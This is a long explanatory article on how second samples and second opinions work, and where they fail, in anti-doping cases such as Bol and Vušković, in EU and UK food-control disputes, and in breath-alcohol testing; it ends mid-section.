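Interpretation matters most for EPO, a hormone that raises red-cell production and so helps endurance athletes. Synthetic versions closely resemble the EPO that the kidneys make, and the laboratory cannot tell from the amount which kind is in a sample. Staff therefore separate the proteins in a gel, where the different forms appear as bands, and interpret an image of the gel. German Sport University Cologne's *Erythropoietin (EPO)* gives a rule for one version of the test, based on WADA's 2014 criteria. A sample is positive if at least two bands in the region associated with synthetic EPO are more intense than the strongest band in the natural region. Analysts use software to adjust the contrast before they decide.

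Faint bands and interference from other material can make that judgement difficult, so a second expert must review the result before the laboratory reports it as adverse or atypical. According to *EPO*, a guide from the anti-doping agency Sport Integrity Australia, only eight people in the world can make this decision, and none is in Australia. The agency describes EPO as the only prohibited substance with such a subjective element. In a 2026 technical document, WADA now also requires a second opinion for findings that an athlete has received another person's blood.

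The expert who gives the second opinion reviews the documents. They can correct a misreading of the image but cannot tell from it that someone loaded the wrong urine into the gel. The B analysis can expose that mistake, but it produces another image that specialists read by the same criteria. Because so few people are qualified to read these images, the two opinions may well share a mistaken view of what an unusual band means.

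A laboratory reports an atypical finding when a result is suspicious but inconclusive. The authority must then investigate before deciding whether to treat the result as adverse. For EPO, the signal may be too weak for a firm identification, or other material in the sample may obscure it. Laboratories also report atypical findings when they cannot tell whether a hormone came from the athlete's own body, and for some livestock drugs, which the athlete may have eaten in contaminated meat. A B analysis can also be atypical, as the Australian runner Peter Bol's was in 2023.

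The authority first checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption, whether a breach of the testing rules caused the result and whether the athlete took the substance by a permitted route. It usually does not have to tell the athlete anything until the investigation is over. It must tell the athlete earlier if it wants the B sample analysed before then, if an event organiser or a team selector asks about pending findings, or if the result suggests a serious illness that needs urgent care.

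### What changes on 1 January 2027

The new rules alter deadlines and record-keeping more than the analysis itself.

| Matter | In force in December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the athlete | No fixed number of days | Within 21 days of the authority receiving the finding |
| Telling the laboratory whether to analyse B | Within 15 days of the A report | Within 30 days, if possible |
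| Going ahead without the athlete | When the athlete declines or cannot make the dates offered | Also when the two sides have not agreed on arrangements 20 days after the request |
| Watching the steps after the opening | Reasonable opportunity, without disturbing the work | On request and with the laboratory director's approval; no part in interpreting the data |
| Repeating a B analysis | Earlier result void | Earlier result void, with the reasons in the case records |
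| B result for a substance the body makes | Mean above the threshold | Mean above the decision limit, which for these substances is the threshold |
| Reduction for accepting the violation and the ban | One year, in some cases | 25% of the ban, up to one year; none for a lifetime ban |

The longer period for deciding on the B analysis helps athletes. However, WADA also recommends doing the analysis within 30 days of the A report, and an authority that takes all the time it is allowed cannot meet both targets. The 21-day deadline for notice is weak because the finding stands even if the authority misses it, and WADA treats the delay only as a matter of the authority's compliance.

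Recording the reasons for a repeat is a modest but useful improvement, because an athlete's expert can then see whether the laboratory had a good reason to discard an earlier B result. WADA has also added a comment that the A result is not necessarily wrong when the B result fails to confirm it, since the substance may have broken down in storage. Some substances do break down this way, and the comment gives authorities a ready explanation when the two results differ.

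The new reduction may discourage some athletes from asking for the B analysis. It takes 25%, or six months, off a two-year ban, so an innocent athlete who would have to pay for the analysis might accept the charge instead. The WADA rules lessen this pressure by giving the athlete another chance to accept if the B result confirms the A.

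## What happens when the A and B samples disagree, or agree and are wrong?

Peter Bol, an Australian runner who had come fourth in the 800 metres at the Tokyo Olympics, gave a urine sample on 11 October 2022. Anti-doping laboratories reported the A bottle as positive for synthetic EPO, then the B bottle as atypical, and finally the A bottle as negative. In other cases, tribunals have thrown out findings even though the two bottles agreed.

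### Three reports on Peter Bol's urine

Staff at the Australian Sports Drug Testing Laboratory thought they had found synthetic EPO in Bol's A sample. *Expert Opinion of Dr. David D. Y. Chen*, by a chemist whom Bol's lawyers later hired, dates the required second opinion to 22 November 2022. Bol heard of the finding in January 2023. Athletics Australia, the national federation, had to suspend him provisionally from 10 January because the World Anti-Doping Code requires this after a positive EPO test.

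The B sample came back atypical in February, so the mandatory suspension ended, and Bol announced that his samples had not matched. Sport Integrity Australia replied in its *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* that an atypical finding "is not the same as a negative test result". It kept the investigation open without giving an end date. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission explained in *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test* (2023) that such a result can come from degraded urine or from a rare inherited variant of EPO that produces confusing bands.

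Bol's lawyer set out the defence in a letter to the agency on 20 March, *Expert opinions in support of Peter Bol's innocence* (Greene, 2023). It enclosed reports by Chen and by four retired Norwegian professors of biochemistry, all of whom read both bottles as negative. Chen argued that the laboratory had tested too much urine. Every analysis used 15 millilitres, the most WADA allows, and Bol's urine was rich in natural EPO, which Chen believed had smeared into the part of the gel where synthetic EPO appears. Bol had also asked for the B analysis to include IEF-PAGE, an older technique that separates proteins by electric charge, but the laboratory did not use it.

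The letter is heated advocacy, but if Chen was right about the cause, the A and B analyses shared the same error because both used the same volume of urine. In that case, the B analysis failed to confirm the A result only because a similar smear looked a little less convincing the second time, and a slightly darker image might have led to a four-year ban for Bol.

Sport Integrity Australia next sent the samples to a different WADA-accredited laboratory and a different EPO expert. According to the agency's *Update on Peter Bol matter*, the experts disagreed about whether the sample was positive or negative, and the A sample was now reported as negative. The agency closed the case on 1 August 2023 and did not publicly explain why the experts had differed. ESPN's *Peter Bol cleared of doping after false-positive test* said the agency had found the positive test wrong, which is somewhat stronger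 than the agency's own wording.

The world championships began 18 days later. Athletics Australia complained that Bol had waited seven months for a resolution and fairly asked why the agency had not ordered the extra analysis sooner. The B analysis had only raised a doubt, and it took a new laboratory and a new expert to change the A result to negative. Bol had no right to either, and got them because the agency chose to investigate that way.

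### What the review of EPO testing changed

WADA announced a review on the day the case closed but maintained that it had no reason to question the method. Almost two months later, the sports-law academic Ordway noted in a commentary, *Peter Bol* (2023), that WADA had still not explained the inconsistent findings or given the review's scope or timing.

In March 2024 WADA published a new technical document on EPO testing, which took effect that June. The arbitrators in another EPO case, against the footballer Mario Vušković, admitted it as evidence partly because they thought it might contain the results of the review. WADA objected that it was irrelevant. Vušković's side argued that it proved laboratories ought to adjust the strength of the signal before interpreting it, which would have supported Chen's theory of overloading. It is unclear how much of the document came from the review. WADA's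 only reported conclusion was that it still had no reason to doubt the method (*Ex-WADA boss defends Bol after 'unusual' twist*, 2024).

David Howman, a former head of WADA, now chairs the Athletics Integrity Unit, which runs anti-doping in world athletics. In the same article, he said the unit had become "very cautious" about provisional suspensions in EPO cases because a B result might not match the A. The unit has limited room for such caution while the Code makes the suspension mandatory. Howman was not sure that anyone had fixed the underlying problem.

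### Earlier conflicts

Bernard Lagat, a 1,500-metre runner then competing for Kenya, missed the 2003 world championships after his A sample tested positive for EPO. The B sample did not confirm the result, and the international federation cleared him. He raced at the top level for more than a decade afterwards without a doping sanction. The B sample served its intended purpose, although the public never got a full account of why the A sample tested positive.

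The American sprinter Marion Jones had the same experience in 2006. Her A sample from the national championships was positive for EPO, her B sample was negative, and the authorities dropped the matter. The next year she admitted in court that she had lied to federal investigators about taking a steroid around the time of the 2000 Olympics. The admission concerned a different drug several years earlier, so it does not prove that the B sample wrongly cleared her, although people sometimes cite it as proof. It does show that a cleared athlete may have doped at some other time, which no analysis of a 2006 sample could have ruled out.

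Tyler Hamilton's case shows much more clearly that a failed confirmation does not establish innocence. Hamilton, an American cyclist, won the time trial at the 2004 Athens Olympics, and a blood test then indicated that he had received someone else's blood. The test needs intact red cells, but the laboratory had destroyed those in the B sample by freezing it, so the sample could not be analysed. The International Olympic Committee dropped the case and Hamilton kept the gold medal. Within weeks he failed the same kind of test at the Tour of Spain, this time with a usable B sample, and received a two-year ban. He admitted to years of doping in 2011 and eventually lost the medal too.

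In 2007 the Spanish cyclist Iban Mayo tested positive for EPO at the Tour de France. The first B analysis was inconclusive, and the Spanish federation cleared him, but the International Cycling Union did not accept this. Another laboratory then analyzed the B sample again and found EPO, and Mayo was out of the sport for two years. Bol's B result was also unclear, but the further laboratory work in his case ended in his favor.

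In both cases an authority decided whether to continue. If an authority could keep ordering analyses until one was positive, athletes would lose much of the protection that the B sample gives. Letting an athlete retest after every failure would also undo much of that protection. Fixing the number and order of further tests in advance would prevent both problems, and would have spared Bol a wait of several months for a second laboratory.

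### When both bottles agree and the finding falls

Diane Modahl, a British 800-metre runner, gave a urine sample at a meeting in Lisbon in June 1994. The ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related hormone, was about 42 to 1 in both the A and B samples. The limit was 6 to 1. The British federation banned her for four years. On appeal in 1995, her side presented evidence that the bottles had stood unrefrigerated in the summer heat and that bacteria in such urine can make testosterone. The appeal panel lifted the ban.

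Modahl's urine spoiled after the official had divided it, but both bottles were affected because they stood in the same heat. Even the best laboratory would have confirmed the result from the B bottle, because the testosterone really was there. Evidence about storage and experiments on how warmth affects urine helped Modahl instead.

Rutger Beke, a Belgian triathlete, tested positive for EPO in September 2004. A Flemish disciplinary commission suspended him for 18 months in March 2005, then reversed its decision that August. Beke had argued that his sample was degraded and that the test had mistaken an unrelated protein for synthetic EPO. Belgian biochemists later argued in print that hard exercise can put enough protein into urine to cause such a mistake. Anti-doping scientists disputed this, so it is less certain that Beke's result was a false positive than that Modahl's was. If Beke's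 defence was correct, the error came from how the test responded to his urine, and the B sample could repeat it because both bottles held the same urine.

### Mario Vušković and the limits of agreement

Vušković, a Croatian defender at the German football club Hamburger SV, raised a similar objection and lost. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award, *CAS 2023/A/9550 Mario Vušković v. DFB & NADA*, gives an unusually full account of how experts argue over two results that agree.

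He gave a urine sample at the club's training ground on 16 September 2022. A laboratory in Kreischa, near Dresden, found synthetic EPO in the A bottle, and Yvette Dehnes, who directs the anti-doping laboratory in Oslo, confirmed the result. In December the same Kreischa laboratory analysed the B bottle with the same method, and Dehnes confirmed that result too.

The method, SAR-PAGE, is a version of the gel test that separates proteins by size. Natural EPO forms a dense dark band. Synthetic EPO is mostly a little heavier and travels less far, so urine containing both can show a "mixed band", dense at the bottom with a faint grey area above. Under WADA's 2022 criteria, the grey area indicates synthetic EPO if it reaches beyond a reference line that analysts draw through the band of Dynepo, a synthetic product.

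Chen, who had also advised Bol, accepted that there was a smear above Vušković's natural band but blamed overloading. Chen said that when the gel holds too much protein, there are "not enough horses to pull the load", and some of the natural EPO trails behind. Chen pointed to bulges at the upper corners of the band as a typical sign of overloading.

The experts for the anti-doping bodies showed the gel images at different exposure times to distinguish between the two explanations. When the exposure of the B image fell from 330 seconds to 60, the bulges disappeared but the grey area above the reference line remained. They concluded that overexposure had caused the bulges. The director of the Kreischa laboratory said staff had run samples more concentrated than Vušković's without producing a comparable grey area, and another expert testified that the sample held too little protein to overload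 the gel.

The comparison experiments provide fairly strong evidence against overloading. On this point they are stronger evidence than the B result, because an overloaded gel could have misled the laboratory both times. Their weakness is that they came from the laboratory whose work was in dispute.

The arbitrators' reasoning was weaker when they interpreted the images themselves. Software that plots the darkness of the band had found one peak, whereas Chen thought a mixture should produce two. The opposing experts replied that the software was not designed for smears. The arbitrators, all lawyers, went further and interpreted a slight distortion of the curve as a sign of a second peak hidden by the first. They may well have been right, but nobody had measured the distortion, so it was weak support for a ban.

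Vušković did not formally challenge the method, and he had to prove that overloading had occurred. The arbitrators held that he had not proved it. A German football tribunal had banned him for two years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Four-year period of ineligibility imposed on Mario Vušković* (2024) reports that the arbitrators doubled the ban to four years in August 2024, counted from 15 November 2022. He then appealed to Switzerland's highest court, complaining that arbitrators without medical training had judged technical images and that WADA forbids the eight members of its EPO expert group from helping athletes. Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_474/2024* reports that the court swiftly dismissed both arguments.

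The complaint about the eight experts deserved more attention, because three of them testified against Vušković. An athlete has to find a specialist outside the group, and a tribunal can then discount that specialist for having less experience with the test.

### More checks for conflicting results than for matching ones

Vušković's lawyer, Greene, had also represented Bol. With Bol's consent, he used the earlier file to ask why the Australian case had involved extra rounds of purification and a second blotting step, which reduces false signals from other proteins. The arbitrators answered that the laboratory had taken those steps because Bol's B result was atypical. They said the rules did not require more work in Vušković's case because neither the laboratory nor Dehnes had any doubts. They rejected Chen's suggestion of a cross-check by IEF-PAGE for the same reason. The German tribunal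 had already refused a further analysis of the urine, known as a C sample, because the anti-doping rules do not provide for one.

This saves laboratory time, but an athlete gets fewer further checks when both analyses go wrong in the same way than when they go wrong in different ways.

A different method would also have errors. Dehnes told the arbitrators that laboratories prefer SAR-PAGE largely because concentrated urine after exertion does not interfere with it as it does with IEF-PAGE, the technique in use when Beke was tested. IEF-PAGE might therefore have been a poor tie-breaker for a footballer tested after training. But a clear positive from a method that separates proteins on another principle would have been stronger evidence against Chen's objection about overloading than a second SAR-PAGE gel.

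WADA does require such an outside check for one known error that can affect both samples. Some people inherit a variant of the EPO gene, and their natural EPO can look synthetic on the gel in both the A and B samples. Dehnes's opinion on the A sample therefore came with a warning to disregard it if Vušković had the variant, which a DNA test can determine. There is no comparable routine for a cause of error that scientists have not yet recognised, so the athlete has to discover and prove it.

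### How often does the B sample fail to confirm?

B samples usually confirm the A finding, according to *Doping suspension lifted after samples didn't match, says Peter Bol*, an Associated Press report published by Business Standard. The report gave no figure, and neither WADA nor the large federations appear to publish one. Counting the famous cases would not give a reliable rate, because outsiders tend to hear of a failed confirmation only when a suspension or a leak has already made the A finding public, and they rarely hear of athletes who waived the B analysis.

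Even a published rate would need careful reading, because a B sample can fail to confirm either when the A finding was false or when the B analysis misses a substance that was there. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 A findings are false, and that the B analysis misses the substance in 2% of the real cases, through decay or a weak signal, and detects the error in 90% of the false ones. Then 64 B samples fail to confirm, and 19 of those belong to athletes who had taken the drug. If only 10 of the 1,000 A findings are false, about 29 B samples fail to confirm, and about 20 of those belong to athletes who had taken the drug.

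These numbers are invented, but athletes whose B sample fails to confirm the A result can be mostly innocent or mostly guilty, depending on how good the A analysis is. The better the first test, the more likely a conflict comes from a fault in the second. In the first example, five innocent athletes also have a B result that confirms the false finding, and a non-confirmation rate would not include them. To estimate their number, WADA would have to send laboratories clean samples chosen to resemble difficult real ones and count how often both bottles come back positive.

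### What a failed confirmation proves

If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, the charge of presence is legally unproven. Arbitrators have to be "comfortably satisfied" that a violation occurred, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two official analyses that contradict each other should not meet it.

An athlete whose B sample does not confirm the A sample may still have doped. Hamilton had, and his B sample failed because it had been frozen. The disagreement shows only that something differed between the two analyses, such as the condition of the urine, the strength of the signal or the judgement of the person reading the gel. An authority may reasonably look for the cause, or for other evidence of use.

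Bol's position is stronger than that of an athlete with only a conflicting B result, because a second laboratory's work led to the A sample itself being reported as negative. He still faced suspicion. At the Vušković hearing in May 2024, WADA's general counsel, Ross Wenzel, mentioned that investigators had found a screenshot on Bol's phone of an article about taking small doses of EPO. Wenzel said Bol had saved it about five weeks before the test and had told investigators that he read a lot of things. Greene called the remark defamatory. Howman thought Bol might have been under suspicion but had broken no rule.

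Saving an article is weak evidence of doping, and the agency that had investigated Bol brought no charge. Anti-doping law has no verdict of "probably guilty", and an athlete should be free to compete on the same terms as everyone else once a charge against them has failed.

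## What can a food business demand after a failed official sample?

In the European Union, a food business whose product fails an official test can demand a "second expert opinion". The law guarantees only a documentary review, not a new analysis. The business may find that nobody kept any material to retest, unlike an athlete, who normally has a sealed B bottle.

Article 35(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/625* (2017), which governs official checks along the food chain, lets a food business pay for another qualified expert to review the records of the sampling and analysis.

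Under paragraph 2, officials must take enough material for a second opinion and a possible further analysis if the business asks for this at the time of sampling and it is "relevant, appropriate and technically feasible". They have to consider how common the hazard is in the goods and how it is distributed, how fast the material perishes and how much of it there is. If they can't take enough, they must tell the business. The business therefore has to ask before it knows whether there will be anything to dispute.

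Under paragraph 3, each country may let the business, again at its own expense, take a dispute to another official laboratory, which then settles it. The *Commission Notice on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/625* (2024) states that this route exists only where national legislation provides for it.

Under paragraph 4 of Article 35, authorities must still act promptly against risks to health, animal welfare and, in some cases, the environment. Officials can therefore pull a product from sale while the company's expert is still reading the records. Article 35 does not provide for compensation if the expert later proves the officials wrong.

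Under the Commission's notice, authorities may not charge a fee for using the right, and the right does not extend to samples that officials take for other purposes, such as tracking an animal disease. The regulation leaves several matters to each country, including the expert's qualifications, the storage of extra material and what the authorities do with the second result, even when it contradicts the first.

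### The procedure in Ireland

The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Guidance for Food Business Operators Supervised by the Health Service Executive* (2024) sets out one national version. It gives these deadlines:

| Step | Working days allowed |
|---|---|
| Business asks for a documentary review after learning the result | 7 |
| Business names its expert and lists the records it wants | 7 |
| Expert completes the review after receiving the records | 15 |
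| Business disputes the result and asks for a second official laboratory | 10 |
| First laboratory names the second one | 10, or longer if it gives notice |
| Business confirms that it wants to go ahead | 10 |

The steps add up to 59 working days, or almost twelve weeks, before the second laboratory starts work. That excludes the time the health service takes to acknowledge the request and hand over the records. A business that misses one of its own deadlines loses the right to the rest of the procedure.

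The health service can object to the expert a business chooses but cannot veto the choice. The expert may read printed records during the review but not copy them. The laboratory whose result is in dispute, not the business, chooses the second official laboratory. This is a weakness in the scheme, though both laboratories must be accredited and the business may watch staff prepare the sample for dispatch.

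An Irish officer who takes a sample with a prosecution in mind must, where practicable, divide it into three parts, as officials at UK ports do. The business can have its part analysed wherever it likes, but its result has a lower status than the official one because the official certificate counts as proof until someone shows the contrary.

The Irish authority also lists many products for which officers need not supply a second portion. Some of them change in storage. The preservative sulphur dioxide gradually disappears from sausages, so a late retest might clear a product that had broken the limit. Histamine, which can cause food poisoning, may increase in stored fish, and a late retest might then confirm a false positive. Bottled water being tested for nitrite can be stored for at most one day, but the retest procedure can take twelve weeks.

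Inspectors may also buy food online without identifying themselves, so nobody from the business is there to ask for a second portion. In such cases, Ireland allows only a documentary review. The Commission would like authorities to order enough units for a second opinion where they can.

### Toxin in a few nuts

A second portion can mislead when contamination is patchy. Suppose that one peanut in 2,000 in a shipment is mouldy, and that each mouldy nut contains 10,000 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 per kilogram. The shipment averages 5 micrograms per kilogram, over a limit of 2. An official collects 3,000 nuts and divides them, still whole, into three portions of 1,000. Each portion has a 61% chance of containing no mouldy nuts, while a portion with one will average 10 micrograms per kilogram. If the official portion fails, the importer's portion still has a 61% chance of being clean, even though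 the shipment is illegal and neither laboratory has made an error.

The usual remedy is to grind the whole sample before dividing it, as Irish laboratories do when they blend or mill samples to test for mould toxins. In the example, the 3,000 nuts have a 78% chance of including at least one mouldy nut, and one is enough to bring the ground sample to 3.3 micrograms per kilogram. All three portions then exceed the limit, so competent laboratories will agree.

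Grinding can hurt the importer, however. In a legal shipment with one mouldy nut in 10,000 and an average of 1 microgram of toxin per kilogram, the 3,000-nut sample has a 26% chance of including a mouldy nut. If it does, the official analyst, the importer's analyst and the umpire will all find too much toxin, and only a new sample from the shipment could reveal that the first was unrepresentative. Had the nuts stayed whole, the importer's portion would have had a 90% chance of being clean.

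Grinding is still the better arrangement because it makes the retest a good check on the laboratories, whereas a disagreement over whole nuts reveals nothing about the quality of either laboratory's work. With ground nuts, officials have to control the risk of an unlucky draw by sampling widely. Walker (2016), in *Government Chemist Programme Referee Cases Update*, notes that officials may combine up to 100 small samples when they test for mould toxins. Walker also describes a dispute over ochratoxin A, another mould toxin, in ground black pepper. The officials had combined many small samples but had not mixed them into a slurry, and had no advice on how to make the material uniform and divide it.

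A second sample is less useful for checking a finding of bacteria. Suppose one pack in 20 contains salmonella, and an officer who tests five packs finds it in one. Another five packs from the same batch have a 77% chance of all being clean, so a clean second set would not show that the first finding was wrong. The regulation's preamble therefore gives microbiological analysis as a case where a second test may be irrelevant, and Ireland lists it among the tests for which officers need not supply a second portion.

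That is sensible for public health, but it leaves the business with little protection against a laboratory mistake. If a technician accidentally transfers bacteria from one sample to another, the records may look normal.

### Rival experts in court

The European courts have treated counter-analysis as part of a fair hearing, but they have not given accused businesses the right to have an independent third party settle a disputed result.

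In October 1976, inspectors in Vienna took two samples of smoked meat from Helmut Bönisch's firm and left him counter-samples from the same pieces. The Federal Food Control Institute found 2.7 and 3.0 parts per billion of the carcinogen benzopyrene, above the maximum of 1 that the courts accepted. An institute at Vienna's veterinary university analysed the counter-samples and found 0.75 and 0.12. The trial court appointed the food institute's director as its neutral expert, although the director's report had led to the prosecution. The director could attend throughout and question the defence's scientist, who was only a witness and had to return to the public gallery after testifying. Bönisch received a two-month prison sentence, which Austria's president later commuted to a fine.

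In *Bönisch v. Austria* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights held that the trial had been unfair. The director looked more like a prosecution witness than a neutral adviser, so the trial court should have treated the defence's scientist equally. The European Court did not decide which laboratory was right about the meat.

In 1983 an inspector took three sets of samples from two tanks belonging to Karl Brandstetter, an Austrian wine merchant: an official set, a counter-sample for Brandstetter and a reserve. The Federal Agricultural Chemical Research Institute found too few natural extracts and minerals, and its tasters concluded that the wine contained added water. Another federal institute analysed the counter-samples for Brandstetter and found adequate levels, though six of its seven tasters thought that at least one sample contained added water. The trial court then had the reserve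 samples analysed at the agricultural institute, under a chemist who had taken no part in the first analysis. The chemist confirmed the institute's finding, and the court fined Brandstetter and confiscated 27,000 litres of wine.

In *Brandstetter v. Austria* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights found nothing unfair in this. It held that working for the same institute as the accuser does not alone make an expert biased, and that a defendant has no right to further experts merely because the court's expert agrees with the prosecution. The ruling is reasonable about the expert's honesty, but the tie-breaking analysis was still weak because it could repeat any error in the institute's instruments or procedures.

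Brandstetter's next retest did him more harm. He wanted to sue the state, and a court allowed fresh samples to be taken from the sealed tanks. A chemist from a branch of the agricultural institute found that they resembled the counter-samples more than the official ones, which could have supported Brandstetter's case. But the chemist concluded that someone had added alcohol, glycerine or minerals to the wine after the inspection, and Brandstetter served 31 days in prison for tampering with evidence.

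Brandstetter may well have been guilty, since the chemist had ruled out ageing as the explanation and the defence did not dispute the figures. But the four sets of results could also mean that the institute had measured the official and reserve samples too low. The Strasbourg judges accepted that Brandstetter had good reason to doubt this second chemist's neutrality, but still found no breach, partly because nobody, including the defence, had asked Brandstetter's own analyst about methods or results.

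The Strasbourg court found a breach only in Brandstetter's defamation case, which did not concern the wine analyses. An Austrian court had convicted him for accusing the inspector of using a dirty bucket and bottles with water in them. On appeal, the judges relied on written submissions from the prosecutor that the defence had never received. The Strasbourg court held that each side in a criminal case must be able to know and comment on the other's evidence.

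The European Court of Justice considered counter-samples in a case about sausages. German inspectors took jars of Plumrose sausages from shops on six occasions between 1997 and 1999. They left a second sample in the shop each time, but none reached Plumrose or Joachim Steffensen, who supervised its products. Shops generally kept such samples for only a month. Laboratories reported that the sausages were of a lower grade than stated on the label, and the local authority fined Steffensen 500 marks.

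In *Steffensen* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that a manufacturer facing a fine has a right to a second opinion, and that this right is worthless in practice unless the manufacturer learns about the sample. The court rejected Germany's argument that manufacturers could make contracts requiring shops to tell them about samples. The case arose under a 1989 directive, but according to the Commission's notice, Article 35 has the same purpose of protecting the right of appeal by giving it a sound factual basis.

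The judges required German courts to exclude a result that a business had been unable to check only when using it would make the hearing unfair. To decide this, a court must consider whether the analysis belongs to a technical field unfamiliar to its judges, whether it is likely to dominate their decision, and whether the accused still has a real opportunity to comment on it. This is more flexible than the approach in sport, where Tong Wen's ban was overturned because she had no chance to attend the B analysis. It also gives an authority less reason to take care, since a court may accept a result even if the authority never told the manufacturer about the sample.

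### The Government Chemist as umpire

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it kept a version of Article 35. The British text, *Second expert opinion*, lets the "appropriate authority" decide whether a dispute may go to "an official laboratory". The EU text says "another" official laboratory, so the British wording, read literally, would let the first laboratory check its own result. In practice, the third portion of a formal sample goes to the Government Chemist. Braybrook (2025), in *The Government Chemist*, traces the idea of a central umpire to a parliamentary committee of 1874, which proposed giving the job to the government's chemists at Somerset House in London.

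The caseload is small. Food Safety News' *Government Chemist sees cases reduce because of pandemic* (2021) reported seven cases in 12 months, and the head of the office, Paul Hancock, called this significantly lower than usual. An annual review by the Government Chemist later recorded a flurry of cases just after the pandemic, followed by a decline. Numbers rose again in 2024, which the Government Chemist attributed to more sampling by local authorities and greater awareness of the appeal route. The officials won three of the four 2024 disputes that the umpire had decided, but a fifth case decided for the trader would have cut their share from 75% to 60%.

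The office can put far more work into a sample than a routine laboratory can. According to *Review of Referee Cases* (Hancock, 2023), staff first check that there is a dispute, then try out the method before using it on the sample. They use more than one technique, and a second scientist witnesses the important steps.

Using a second technique can matter more than repeating the first one, as a dispute over cumin shows. In January 2015, the UK's Food Standards Agency recalled ground cumin that appeared to contain almond protein, an allergen. The manufacturer suggested that the test kits had reacted to mahaleb, a spice made from the seeds of a kind of cherry. Walker reports that three brands of kit all gave positive results on the cumin, with readings from 1.4 to 11.1 milligrams per kilogram. Each kit used antibodies, which can react to several related plants. A DNA test then found mahaleb,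 and mass spectrometry found no protein fragments unique to almond.

The three kits had therefore agreed on the wrong plant. The same techniques found almond and no mahaleb in a sample of paprika, so further testing doesn't always favour the manufacturer. Walker also warned that the cumin could still put allergic people at risk, because it contained proteins similar to almond's.

Sometimes no available technique can settle the dispute. A retailer sold squid from New Zealand as arrow squid, but the public analyst reported DNA consistent with an Argentine species. The company's laboratory found arrow squid. When the Government Chemist's staff compared the DNA with two public databases, both species matched equally well in each. Scientists had sequenced too few specimens to distinguish the two species reliably, and the umpire concluded that both laboratories had justified their findings.

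Walker quotes the American judge Robert Jackson's remark about the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". The Government Chemist aims instead to have the final word because its findings are right, but Walker accepts that uneven samples and the limits of current science can make this difficult or impossible.

### Codex and American law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Guidelines for Settling Disputes over Analytical (Test) Results* (CXG 70-2009) set out a procedure for governments to follow when laboratories in the importing and exporting countries disagree about the same consignment. The two sides first share information about their methods and results and consider whether measurement uncertainty explains the difference. If that fails, they can turn to further analysis, including by a third laboratory that both accept. The guidelines do not cover disputes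 about sampling, such as the problem of the mouldy nut, and they give the company that owns the goods no right of its own.

Checking the measurement uncertainty first can avoid an unnecessary retest. Two results are commonly considered compatible if the gap between them does not exceed √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²), where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their stated uncertainties. In a British dispute over hexachlorobenzene, a toxic pesticide, in tea, both sides had used routine methods with an uncertainty of ±50%. With that uncertainty, readings of 0.06 and 0.03 milligrams per kilogram would be compatible, because they differ by 0.03, which is less than the 0.034 given by the formula. The two laboratories would not disagree scientifically, even if a legal limit lay between their results.

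In the United States, section 702(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to provide part of an official sample, on request, to the owner of the product or anyone named on its label. A manufacturer in Plumrose's position could therefore ask the FDA for sausages instead of relying on a shop to keep them, if it knew about the sample. The section does not provide an umpire to resolve conflicting results, so a court may have to weigh the company's result against the agency's.

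The FDA's regulations limit the right considerably. Inspectors normally collect at least twice the amount they expect to need, but not if that would cost more than $150 or if the sample is perishable. The agency completes its own analysis and sets aside material for trial exhibits before the company receives a share of what remains. Inspectors also need not collect the double quantity from imports, so an American importer in the fig importer's position might have nothing left to test.

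## How can a driver contest a breath reading?

A driver who fails a breath test usually cannot have the original sample retested, because police rarely keep the breath that the machine analysed. A new sample is a poor substitute because the body absorbs alcohol for a while after drinking and then gradually breaks it down, so a later test measures a different concentration even if both tests are accurate.

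Blood alcohol typically falls by about 15 milligrams per 100 millilitres each hour, though the rate ranges from roughly 10 to 25 between people. When the British government reviewed its rules in 2012, a driver could have up to 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, or 35 micrograms in 100 millilitres of breath. The two limits are equivalent if blood contains 2,300 times as much alcohol as breath. On that ratio, a breath reading of 41 corresponds to 94 milligrams in the blood, which would fall to 79 after an hour at the typical rate. A driver who gave blood an hour after the breath test would therefore fail the first test and pass the second, even though both were accurate.

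Someone who drank just before the arrest may still be absorbing alcohol, so the reading may be higher than their level while driving. British courts normally assume that a driver had at least as much alcohol at the time of the offence as in the specimen, as the Home Office (1983) explained in a circular. Prosecutors therefore don't have to calculate the earlier level, but the assumption disadvantages drivers whose level was still rising.

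### Two breaths into one machine

Because a later test is hard to interpret, most of the checking happens on the spot, with a second breath. British police take two specimens in quick succession, according to the official notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015*. Under section 8 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, they use the lower reading and disregard the other, so in effect both must exceed the limit.

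Canada's Criminal Code also uses the lower of two results, from samples that must be taken at least 15 minutes apart. It treats the results as conclusive only if, once each is rounded down to a multiple of 10, they differ by no more than 20 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

A second breath is a good check for alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink or a belch, which inflates the reading. Mouth alcohol fades within minutes, so the second result tends to be lower. The Canadian interval gives it time to disappear, but two British specimens may be close enough together for it to affect both. The New Hampshire Department of Safety's *Breath Alcohol Procedure Using the Intoxilyzer 9000 Instrument* (2018) requires the operator to watch the driver for 20 minutes before the test, and for another 20 if the driver belches or vomits. An erratic blow may also make the two readings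 differ.

In 1986 the Home Secretary told Parliament that British police would continue to offer a blood or urine test when a driver's two breath readings were far apart (Hansard, 1986). An English appeal judgment published by The National Archives describes a driver whose first two readings differed considerably. The officer offered him or her a choice between giving two more breath samples and giving a specimen of blood or urine. The driver chose breath, and the prosecution relied on the lower reading of the second pair, 59 micrograms.

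A fault in the instrument affects both breaths, so the two readings can agree and still be wrong. If a machine reads 20% high, a driver with a true level of 34 micrograms will get two readings of about 41. A substance that the machine mistakes for alcohol also raises both readings. Acetone, which builds up in the breath of some dieters and diabetics, is a known example. The Home Secretary's 1986 statement confirmed that the acetone detector in one of Britain's two approved machines had needed improvement.

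### Britain's statutory option

Britain used to let some drivers replace their breath readings. When Parliament allowed breath machines as evidence in 1981, nobody in Britain had used them for that purpose, and people doubted their reliability. Under the "statutory option" in the earlier text of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a driver whose lower reading was no more than 50 micrograms could ask to give a blood or urine sample instead. If the driver gave that sample, neither breath reading counted.

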